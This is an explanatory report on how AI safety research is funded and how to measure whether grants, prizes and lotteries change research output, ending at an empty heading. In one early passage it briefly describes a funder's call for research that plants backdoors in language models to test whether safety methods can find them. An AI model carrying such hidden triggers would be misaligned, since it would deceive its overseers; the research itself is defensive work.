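# Do Grants, Prizes and Performance Pay Increase AI Safety Research?

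## Who pays for AI safety research, and in what forms

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to reduce the harm they could do. A large branch of it is alignment research, which the British government's AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for AI safety research, and foundations are paying far more in 2026 than they did in 2025.

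Two examples show the kinds of research that funders support. Open Philanthropy, in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), asked for more experiments with backdoors, which are hidden tendencies to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A researcher plants a backdoor in a language model, then checks whether standard safety methods can find or remove it. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. With today's optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. Theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether a developer could use that to steer training towards safer models.

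The Stanford plan includes testing whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, which would also interest a team that doesn't work on safety. Safety research often overlaps in this way with capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Any total for "safety spending" therefore depends on which of the overlapping work is counted as safety research.

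AI safety research is done in AI labs, universities, non-profits and government institutes. The labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they employ their own safety teams. The non-profits include Redwood Research in the United States, and the best-known government institute is the British one. The whole field is small compared with the AI industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the labs' staffing and concluded that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

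### The forms of payment

The forms differ mainly in when the money arrives. The later it comes, the more of the risk of failure falls on the researcher.

With a grant, the funder pays before the work is done, on the strength of a proposal or a person, and loses the money if the research fails. Economists call this push funding. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered about $40 million in grants of $50,000 to $5 million for salaries, computing time, access to the labs' models and new professors setting up a laboratory. Grant sizes now vary much more widely. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a platform for public grantmaking, reports that the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging about $3,000 each, with decisions taking five days on average. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, made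 a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

Employers pay salaries monthly while the work is under way. The employer still bears the risk of failure, but can redirect the researcher partway through, which a grantmaker usually cannot. Performance pay is an arrangement in which part of the pay rises with a measured result, and a funder can offer the same arrangement to a whole organisation. Lab salaries also influence pay elsewhere. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher pay so that they can compete for the best people.

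Some donors give compute, the computer chips and running time used to train, run and study AI models. In the largest such gift to date, the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged in October 2026 to give compute that it valued at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, Britain has no major AI developer of its own and is seeking a leading role in testing other people's systems. Most of the compute will go to the wider British research community, and a portion will go to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London.

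A donor of compute bears the risk of failure, as a grant funder does, but the recipient has less freedom because processor hours cannot be used to hire a supervisor. It is also unclear how much compute Nvidia's pledge will provide. Nvidia valued the gift itself, will deliver it through British cloud companies in its own partner programme, and has not yet settled the providers or the commercial terms. The line between safety and capability research is also hard to draw here, because SOFAIR's stated field is new open-source AI architectures and more accessible ways to develop AI.

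A bounty is paid after the work is done. The payer sets a fixed sum for each result that meets a stated test, and any number of people can claim it. The AI Security Institute has run a bounty programme for new ways of testing models and for agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. Anyone whose work fails the test is paid nothing. The payer risks writing a test that people can pass without producing anything useful.

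A prize is money that a funder promises in advance for the best or first answer to a stated problem. Prizes and bounties are both called pull funding, but usually only one or a few entrants can win a prize, so even competent entrants may go unpaid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for whoever starts a certain kind of inspection between AI labs, aimed at security failures such as leaks and escapes from test environments. This rewards a safety practice more than research. Tallinn has promised $5 million outright and up to $5 million more, at one dollar for every two from other funders. The fund says it will also consider ordinary grants to people preparing an inspection, presumably because few can afford to prepare one in the hope of winning.

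The last form is the retroactive prize, in which a funder rewards finished work that turned out well. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from the people in charge of them, had awarded $75,000 in retroactive prizes by the end of September 2026, along with $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. The funder takes almost no risk because it sees the work before paying. The researcher may fail, or may succeed and still not be paid. Because the rewarded research is already done, a retroactive prize has an effect only if other researchers come to expect the next one or the winner uses the money to continue working.

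### The sums in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Government funding has been flatter. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for the financial year 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund with government, corporate and philanthropic backers. In the table, the figures for Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation come from Manifund.

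| Funder | Amount | Form | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m committed in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Grants | Non-profits, academics, new organisations |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $60m in 2025; aim of $200m in 2026 | Grants, mostly by donors it advises | Organisations in the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m in 2025; $63m in the main round of 2026 (all causes) | Grants | 88 grants in 2025; 115 in 2026 |
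| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025; over $130m in preparation in June 2026 | Grants | No list published by 1 November 2026 |
| UK government | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year to 2029/30 | Public budget | AI Security Institute |
| Alignment Project | £27m in total since July 2025 | Grants and compute | 60 projects in the first round |
| NVIDIA | $250m over five years, pledged October 2026 | Compute | British researchers |

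Funding from the thirteen funders in Manifund's digest totals about $570 million for 2025 and is expected to total about $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 one, so the field's income depends heavily on one organisation's judgement. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the first version of the digest, from July, notes that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been around for years, and that the growing prominence of AI has brought in few large new ones.

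These totals are uncertain. They include some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Some of the 2026 figures are close to guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that the organisation has since taken down. Manifund expects $40 million from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, based on private communications, but Manifund's own grants database lists an estimate of $25 million. The 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving also differ. Manifund gets $409 million by adding two of the foundation's published funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The foundation's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of activities, and its public grants database omits some very large grants, including the one to Resolution.

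Sorting funding by cause adds more uncertainty. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending went to AI, based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations, each assigned to one or two causes. Another analyst could reasonably reach a noticeably different figure.

Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry, covers three. Much of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and later, so comparing that money with the papers published in 2026 would make the grants look less productive than they are.

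Labs' internal spending on safety is even harder to establish. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a company post of September 2026. Aditya Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the figure was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on machines, so a share of compute understates it. The figures cover only one week at one lab and rely on the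 lab's own classification.

The 6% can't be converted directly into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that covers far more than research. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of it went to research, 6% of that share would be $120 million in three months, more than Nvidia has pledged to Britain for two years. On almost any assumption, a single lab's internal choices move as much safety compute as the largest public gift. Labs give much less to outsiders. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and the labs' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, reported just over $5 million for 11 recipients in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

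Counting publications instead of compute does not solve the problem. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify the labs' research outputs from their titles. It warns readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two labs, because DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers and the others' came from company websites.

### What a payment adds

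The counterfactual effect of a payment is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Funders can learn little about this effect from the size of the payment. OpenAI told Business Today that its money for the Alignment Project would not change the selection process, but would let the fund support more of the projects that had passed review. If so, the counterfactual effect is whatever those extra projects produce beyond what the same people would have done anyway.

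Crowding out happens when a payment replaces money or effort that would have come anyway. For example, if a British university had set aside money for computing time but spent it on something else after Nvidia announced its gift, the gift would have crowded out that money.

Money and skilled grantmakers are complementary inputs, meaning that each raises the effect of the other. A foundation with a billion dollars cannot spend it well without people to judge proposals. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. Its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* told applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Employers have an incentive to make a job sound important when recruiting, but the staffing figures also suggest large sums per person. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams,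 which comes to about $23 million each at a billion dollars a year.

Anyone designing or evaluating a payment for AI safety research first needs to know whether it changes how much research people do and how good that research is, or only which funder is credited. The second question is what else has to be in place, such as compute, supervisors and trained researchers, before more money has much effect. The third is whether AI labs respond to payment as universities and non-profits do. They may not, because a lab sells the systems that its safety researchers study and decides how much compute they get. There is little direct causal evidence from AI safety on all three questions, and much of what is known comes from fields with a longer record of paying for research.

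## Measuring whether a payment changed the research

To find out whether a payment worked, an evaluator has to choose an outcome to measure, then estimate what the same people would have done without the money. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) advise funders to name the main outcome, and exactly how they will measure it, before the study starts. An evaluator who looks through a dozen outcomes afterwards will usually find one that improved by chance.

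### Choosing an outcome

Papers are the easiest outcome to count, but a count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. It also misses software, datasets and any results that researchers keep private because publishing them could do harm. Papers also take time to appear. Stafford and colleagues assume three to six years from funding to publication in health research. The wait is probably shorter in AI safety, where researchers often post drafts online as soon as they finish them.

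Citations roughly indicate whether other researchers used the work, but they take further years to build up. They also depend on how many people work on the topic. A paper on a neglected safety problem has few possible readers, while a safety paper that also helps capability research can get citations from a much larger field.

The same grants can look like a success when judged by the number of papers but a failure when judged by average citations. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. In all four divisions studied, funding was associated with more publications but roughly 9 to 15 fewer citations per publication, although the difference in citations could be due to chance in one division. Part of the difference may arise because the extra papers are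 newer and have had less time to attract citations.

Averages are a poor guide to speculative research, where a funder may accept many failures for one large success. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that citation results varied more among projects in an Austrian Science Fund scheme for high-risk ideas than among the fund's ordinary grants. About a fifth of the scheme's grantees said their original approach had failed, and nearly two thirds said their project had produced valuable insights even where the first hypothesis did not hold up. Vingre points out in *Funding high-risk research* that funders' monitoring systems rarely count useful dead ends. That omission matters in AI safety, where learning that a method fails may keep a developer from relying on it.

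A funder can instead ask experts to read the finished work and score it. Experts can judge its relevance to safety, which no count captures, as soon as the work is done. But they disagree with each other. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports a trial in which grant applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Agreement was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finished work may be easier to judge than a proposal, but a panel of two or three is probably still too small. AI safety is also a small field, and reviewers know many of the grantees, so the funder should remove names and hide who received money.

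For fellowships and training grants, the natural outcome to measure is whether people stay in the field, which a funder can check after two to five years at little cost. Retention doesn't measure the quality of the work, and some cases are hard to classify, such as a former grantee who joins a lab and splits their time between safety and capability research.

Adoption of a method by AI labs is the closest of these outcomes to what most funders want, but it is also the hardest to use as a measure. There are few labs, they disclose only part of what they do, and they may adopt a method because it improves the product. Most grants would lead to no adoption, however good the research was. Adoption therefore suits a case study of a whole programme better than a comparison between individual grantees.

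Whichever measure the funder chooses, researchers who know it may try to score well on it even when doing so makes their research worse. This problem grows when their pay depends on the score.

### Why funded researchers look better than they should

Comparing applicants who got the money with those who did not is a misleading way to measure its effect, because funders try to pick people who will do well and often succeed.

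Suppose 100 researchers apply for 50 grants. Without a grant, half of them would each publish 10 papers over the next five years, and the other half would each publish 4. The funder picks 40 of the stronger applicants and 10 of the weaker ones, and the grant adds only a tenth of a paper to each recipient's total.

| Group | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Average papers without any grant | Average papers observed |
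|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 10 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Unfunded | 10 | 40 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The funded group publishes 3.7 more papers per person than the unfunded group, or 71% more. The grant caused 0.1 of that difference, and the other 3.6 arose because the funder chose stronger applicants. Crediting the whole difference to the grant is an error called selection bias. A funder who judged applicants better would produce a larger difference even if the grant had the same small effect.

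Funders do have some of this skill. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The pattern persisted after they adjusted for each researcher's record and institution.

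Successful grant applicants may already be cited more than rejected ones before any money arrives. In *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009), papers that successful applicants published after the funding decision could expect 32% more citations than those of rejected applicants. For papers published before the decision, the lead was already 25%. Adjusting for that earlier lead leaves a difference of about 6%, which is uncertain because only half of the study's eight comparisons were statistically significant.

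Economists call this kind of subtraction difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups' output would have kept growing at the same pace without the grant. That assumption fails if the funder picked people who were about to become more productive anyway, as a good grantmaker tries to do. An evaluator can adjust for earlier papers, career stage and institution, but the grantmaker may have seen something in an interview that no database records. Selection can also make grants look less effective than they are, as when a funder prefers newcomers over established researchers.

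Rejected applicants are also an imperfect comparison group because applying may change them. According to Social Science Space's *Simply applying for a competitive grant is a win* (2018), researchers in a Swiss funding programme published more after preparing a proposal, whether or not they won. If so, comparing winners with losers measures the effect of the money but not the effect of holding the competition.

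### Comparing applicants on either side of the funding line

One remedy is to compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, a method known as regression discontinuity. If a funder ranks proposals by score and stops when the money runs out, the last proposal funded and the first one rejected are probably about equally good. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) applied this method to NIH applications from 1980 to 2000.

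In those years NIH reviewers graded each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, and the agency averaged the grades and multiplied by 100. For each competition, Jacob and Lefgren found the score of the last proposal that would have won if officials had followed the ranking strictly. They subtracted this cutoff from every score so they could pool dozens of competitions with different budgets. Then they fitted a smooth curve relating scores to later output and looked for a break at the cutoff. Talent should change gradually with the score, so a sudden break there suggests that the money affected output.

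Funders do not follow the ranking strictly. Among applicants for standard NIH research grants, 8% of those who missed the funding cutoff were funded anyway, and 4% of those who met it were not. Rejected applicants could also revise their proposals and reapply, so 24% of those who first missed the cutoff were eventually funded, compared with 96% of those who met it.

Crossing the line therefore changes the chance of a grant by less than 100 percentage points, so the evaluator has to scale the result up. If those shares held right at the line, the chance of a grant would jump by 72 points, and a jump of 0.36 papers would imply an effect of 0.36 / 0.72, or half a paper per grant. This method is called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, and it assumes that being on the winning side affects output only through the grant. Jacob and Lefgren studied research grants with a more elaborate version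 that also uses the change in the curve's slope at the line.

Jacob and Lefgren also applied their method to papers published before the application, a check that every such study should include. A grant can't affect the past, so the estimated effect should be zero. For postdoctoral fellowships, it was close enough to zero. For research grants, the winners had published 5.5 fewer papers in the preceding ten years than comparable applicants. Jacob and Lefgren concluded that their threshold estimate for those grants was probably too low and that the ordinary estimate, adjusted for scores and past record, was probably too high, so the true effect should lie between the two.

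The result also depends on what rejected applicants do next. Jacob and Lefgren read the acknowledgements in a sample of papers and found an average of 2.45 funding sources per paper. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were no less likely to have at least one source. The method therefore measures the effect of winning this grant compared with the applicant's next best option. That is useful to a single funder that needs to know what its own money added, but it can greatly understate what all funders achieve together. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money that Manifund tracks, so an applicant it rejects may have fewer other funders to turn to than an American biologist would.

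An evaluator needs to track all applicants near the funding cutoff, including those who don't reapply. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’* reports that people who were rejected at first and applied again went on to higher citation impact than people accepted the first time. This probably reflects who reapplies rather than a benefit of rejection. Researchers whose work goes well after a rejection are more likely to reapply, so those whose work goes badly tend to drop out of the data.

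The method is less widely applicable than its popularity suggests. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, warn that it doesn't fit many ways of funding science and call for caution in applying it to federal awards. It needs numerical scores, a funding cutoff that officials mostly follow, and many applicants close to that cutoff. A foundation where one grantmaker approves proposals as they arrive has none of these. It could start by scoring every proposal before deciding, recording each exception, and keeping rejected applicants' details. Even then, the estimate would describe only applicants near the cutoff, so it could help the foundation decide whether to fund a few more projects but not judge the best grants in its portfolio.

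### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

Partial randomisation uses a lottery to remove selection bias. The funder reviews proposals as usual, rejects the poor ones, may fund the outstanding ones outright, and draws lots among the rest. The winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance, even in qualities that nobody recorded.

The British Academy has used partial randomisation since 2022 for its small research grants in the humanities and social sciences. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and a random draw then picks the winners from those. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 a round, and that applicants of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from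 11%. These figures cover only who applies and who wins, and the Academy has no full results yet on the research itself. It extended the trial to 2028 partly because grants last up to two years, so three years had been too short to see the outcomes.

Austria's 1000 Ideas scheme hides applicants' names. The fund's board screens the proposals, an international jury decides which deserve funding, and a draw settles some of the awards. Vingre and colleagues found that past citations mattered less under the lottery and unusual combinations of fields mattered more, but they treat this as only indicative because so few proposals reached the draw. To estimate effects on later research, they mainly used difference-in-differences to compare all funded applicants with all unfunded ones. Their claim that the grants caused more novel research therefore has weaker support than readers might expect from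 a lottery.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for funding in 2013. One study used the draws to measure the effect of funding on output, following 88 people for an average of just under four years. The estimates were compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to almost two fifths more. The Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

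The UK Metascience Unit judges the evidence insufficient to show that partial randomisation is a highly effective tool of funding policy. Its judgement is about using lotteries to choose projects. A funder may still want a lottery to measure the effect of its grants, because even a draw that selects no better than a committee creates a fair comparison group. The funder does lose whatever the committee's judgement would have added, and Li and Agha's results suggest that this loss could be substantial across a wide range of scores. The draw should therefore cover only proposals that reviewers can't reliably separate.

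### Asking grantees what they would otherwise have done

Most funders have neither a sharp funding cutoff nor a lottery, so they ask applicants what would have happened without the money. Vingre and colleagues concluded, largely from such answers, that most of the Austrian projects would not have gone ahead without the grant. These answers are easy to collect and sometimes the only evidence, but there are several reasons to distrust them.

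Grantees have an interest in saying that the money mattered, especially if they hope for more. Many also don't know what they would have done without it. A researcher may believe that the project would have ended without the money, forgetting that a colleague would have shared a grant or that another foundation had shown interest. Who replies can also skew the results. In the Austrian survey, 61.8% of the 102 grantees answered, compared with 29.2% of the 848 unfunded applicants. If rejected applicants who found other money were too busy or too annoyed to answer, the survey would make the scheme look more necessary than it was.

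Follow-on funding has the same weakness as a measure. The Austrian evaluation reports that projects costing €16.32 million raised €47.5 million in follow-on funding, and that each euro brought in at least three more. The ratio is 2.9, but the larger problem is that the total relies on grantees' own reports. Some grantees would have won other grants anyway. To estimate the scheme's effect, the evaluator would have to subtract what similar unfunded applicants raised.

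Funders can reduce these errors by asking factual questions on the application form, before anyone knows who has won. They can ask which other funders the applicant has approached, whether the applicant has a job offer, and how many hours a week the project would get without a grant. Applicants still have a reason to exaggerate, but the funder can later compare their forecasts with what rejected applicants did. Suppose 80% of applicants say they would abandon the project if rejected, but only 40% of those rejected do so. The funder would then have reason to discount winners' claims by a similar amount, although rejected applicants differ somewhat from winners.

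### What a lottery could have detected at the Alignment Project

A fair comparison can still fail to give an answer if too few people take part. The Alignment Project's first round, run by the AI Security Institute, shows how serious this problem is. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Suppose instead that the institute had drawn the 60 by lot. The smallest effect it could reliably have detected would be about

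2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57 standard deviations.

The 60 and the 41 are the numbers of winners and losers. The square root, about 0.20, is the standard error, which shrinks as the groups grow. It is how far apart the two groups' averages would typically be by luck alone if the grants did nothing.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, so the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall below that threshold by chance half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true effect raises the chance of passing the test, called the study's power, to 80%.

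An effect of 0.57 standard deviations would be very large for a research grant. If results followed a bell curve, the average winner would outperform about 71% of the losers. The unsuccessful applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study published about 14 papers in five years. Assuming a standard deviation of 10 papers, a grant would have to add 5.7 papers, an increase of about 40%. Jacob and Lefgren estimate that a standard NIH grant adds roughly one paper, or a tenth of a standard deviation on the same assumption. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,570 winners and as many losers. If a lottery at the Alignment Project had shown no significant difference, the institute could not have concluded that the grants had failed.

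The same formula shows what would help.

| Design | Winners | Losers | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among all 101 shortlisted proposals | 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| Fund the best 30, reject the worst 21, draw among the other 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Draw among all 800 applications | 60 | 740 | 0.38 |
| Pool three rounds the size of the first | 180 | 123 | 0.33 |
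| One round, adjusted for earlier output that explains half the variation | 60 | 41 | 0.40 |

A draw among the middle 50 applicants is the version a funder would most plausibly accept, but it is also the weakest. Opening the draw to all 800 would mean funding poor proposals and would help only moderately, because there would still be only 60 winners. Adjusting for earlier output is the cheapest improvement, but the funder has to collect each applicant's record before the draw, and the adjustment works less well for newcomers, who have little record.

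The grant's effect would be even harder to detect in the real programme. If a third of the rejected applicants found equivalent money elsewhere, the gap between the groups would shrink by a third, and the grant would need an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations to be detectable. The institute also helped all 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, so the rejected applicants received part of the treatment.

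Stafford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sample size for a different experiment, which compared projects chosen by lottery with projects chosen by a panel. They needed 132 funded projects in each group for 90% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which they call moderate. Even a large health funder with 180 suitable applications a year would take more than seven years to reach that number. Trials that vary two inputs at once, such as money and supervision, generally need even larger samples. Stafford and colleagues therefore recommend that funders run trials together. AI safety funders would then have to agree on a common outcome and a common way to record applicants, including those they reject.

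## Giving grants to AI safety researchers

No AI safety funder appears to have published a study of its own grants that uses a lottery or a funding cutoff. The best estimates of a grant's effects come from American medical research, where the NIH has scored and ranked proposals for decades. The NIH studies have large samples, but they cover established researchers in old fields. AI safety is a young field and its funders mostly want to bring people into it, so the medical findings don't apply directly.

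### What grants do in medical research

Jacob and Lefgren estimate that a standard NIH grant of about $1.7 million leads to one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. They found an effect of this size both when they compared applicants around the funding cutoff and when they made an ordinary adjusted comparison. Many rejected applicants found other money and kept working, so the estimate doesn't mean that a paper costs $1.7 million. A later study used the same method on Chile's national research fund and found that grants led to more papers but not better ones.

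An AI safety funder could take the 7% as a warning against paying established researchers for work they would do anyway, but a count of all their papers doesn't show whether grants bring researchers into safety, which matters most in a young field. Suppose a machine-learning researcher would write ten papers on image recognition without a grant, but would write ten on detecting deceptive models if given one. The grant would not change the number of papers, but it would move the researcher's work into safety. To measure that effect, an evaluator would need to count safety papers or years spent on safety.

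*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looks at whole research areas instead of individual applicants. It groups NIH spending by disease, scientific approach and year, and studies how the money affected patenting by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. Promising areas attract both public and private money, so simply comparing areas with more and less NIH funding would credit the NIH with patents that companies would have filed anyway.

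To avoid this, Azoulay and colleagues compared proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff, where winning is mostly luck. If ten proposals from one area fall in that narrow band, about five should win. If seven win, the area gets two extra grants for reasons unrelated to its promise. Using these extra grants, they estimated that an additional $10 million leads to 2.7 more company patents. At $1.7 million per grant, that is roughly one patent for every two or three grants.

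That figure accounts for crowding out. Public money can crowd out a company's research by replacing the company's own spending, or by helping its competitors and so making its research less profitable. Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents on related subjects, including those that did not cite NIH research, so any cuts companies made to their own work would have lowered the total.

Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a funder who counted only patents for that disease would have missed half the effect. AI safety grants probably have wide effects too, but some of the benefit would go to capability research, which the funder may not want. Drug companies also had a commercial reason to use the NIH's findings. An AI lab has a similar reason to adopt a safety method that improves its product, but much less reason to adopt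 one that only adds cost.

### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) provides the most relevant evidence for a field that needs newcomers. Myers studied competitions in which the NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

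Myers also estimated how much money it takes to make scientists move. In simplified form, the value of entering a competition is

a × (money on offer) − b × (distance from the scientist's past work).

The competitions scientists choose to enter reveal a and b. The ratio b/a is the extra money needed to make up for one more unit of distance. Myers's full model also allows for competition between applicants.

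Whether scientists applied for a grant depended far more on how closely its topic matched their past work than on the size of its budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that a 30% change in research direction would cost about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant pays. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that even a modest change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

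The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

These results are a reason to recruit people whose work is already close to safety, and students who have not yet specialised. The $4 million figure is probably much too high for AI, because a machine-learning researcher can often start a safety project with the same skills and computers, whereas a medical laboratory has staff and equipment suited to one line of work. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce useful work, but it did not say how many switched because of a grant.

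Myers knew of no major science funder that paid scientists simply to change their focus, but AI safety funders do. Open Philanthropy, for example, has run a programme of "career development and transition funding" for people at any career stage. The effects Myers found faded within five years, so a funder running such a programme should check whether people are still in the field after the money ends.

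Funding gaps can also cause staff to leave. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payment records to tax and earnings data for staff in laboratories that relied on a single NIH grant. When renewal came more than 30 days late, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. A small AI safety group with one main funder is in a similar position, and its staff have well-paid alternatives in industry. Some would leave for an AI lab's safety team, so the field would lose fewer people than the group would.

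### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round

The first large grant round for AI safety followed a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which planned to award $6 million of it through an open call (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*). *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million, and that the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. The institute then selected 37 teams to share about $7 million (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*).

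Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round and reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dividing $7 million by 43 gives about $163,000 a paper. This can't be meaningfully compared with the apparent price of an extra paper at the NIH, which is ten times as high, because the 43 papers include any that the grantees would have written without the money. Most of the projects also had another year or more to run.

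Open Philanthropy's staff tried to separate projects that needed the round's funding from those that didn't. They thought nine were promising enough for the foundation to consider funding itself and were unlikely to have happened without the round. Four more seemed especially likely to help the field grow. The staff thought some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, and said much the same of eight grants to people and groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They had little confidence in these judgements because they had not examined the projects in depth.

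The foundation then tried to work out what its own money had added. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar before it contributed. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other teams' budgets. The foundation's adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced and four won grants, and his colleagues thought those four would probably have failed at the first stage without him. The staff member who handled the grant thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

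The review's most useful finding was that Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some applicants described their existing research as AI safety without changing it. Myers's results suggest this is hard to avoid, because the researchers who are cheapest to attract are those who have to change their work least, and some of them will not change it at all. Small budgets probably made the problem worse, since they could support a side project but were hardly enough to redirect a research group. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost.

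A funder could check for relabelling by comparing each grantee's papers before and after the award, as Myers did, to see whether the later ones are closer to the problems named in the call. It should do the same for applicants who reached the final stage but were not funded. There were probably about 40 of them in 2015, and nobody appears to have followed them up.

Comparing applicants would miss some effects. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals, which could have brought in far more money than the original round. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from the institute, but was unsure whether the grant round had also contributed.

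### What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

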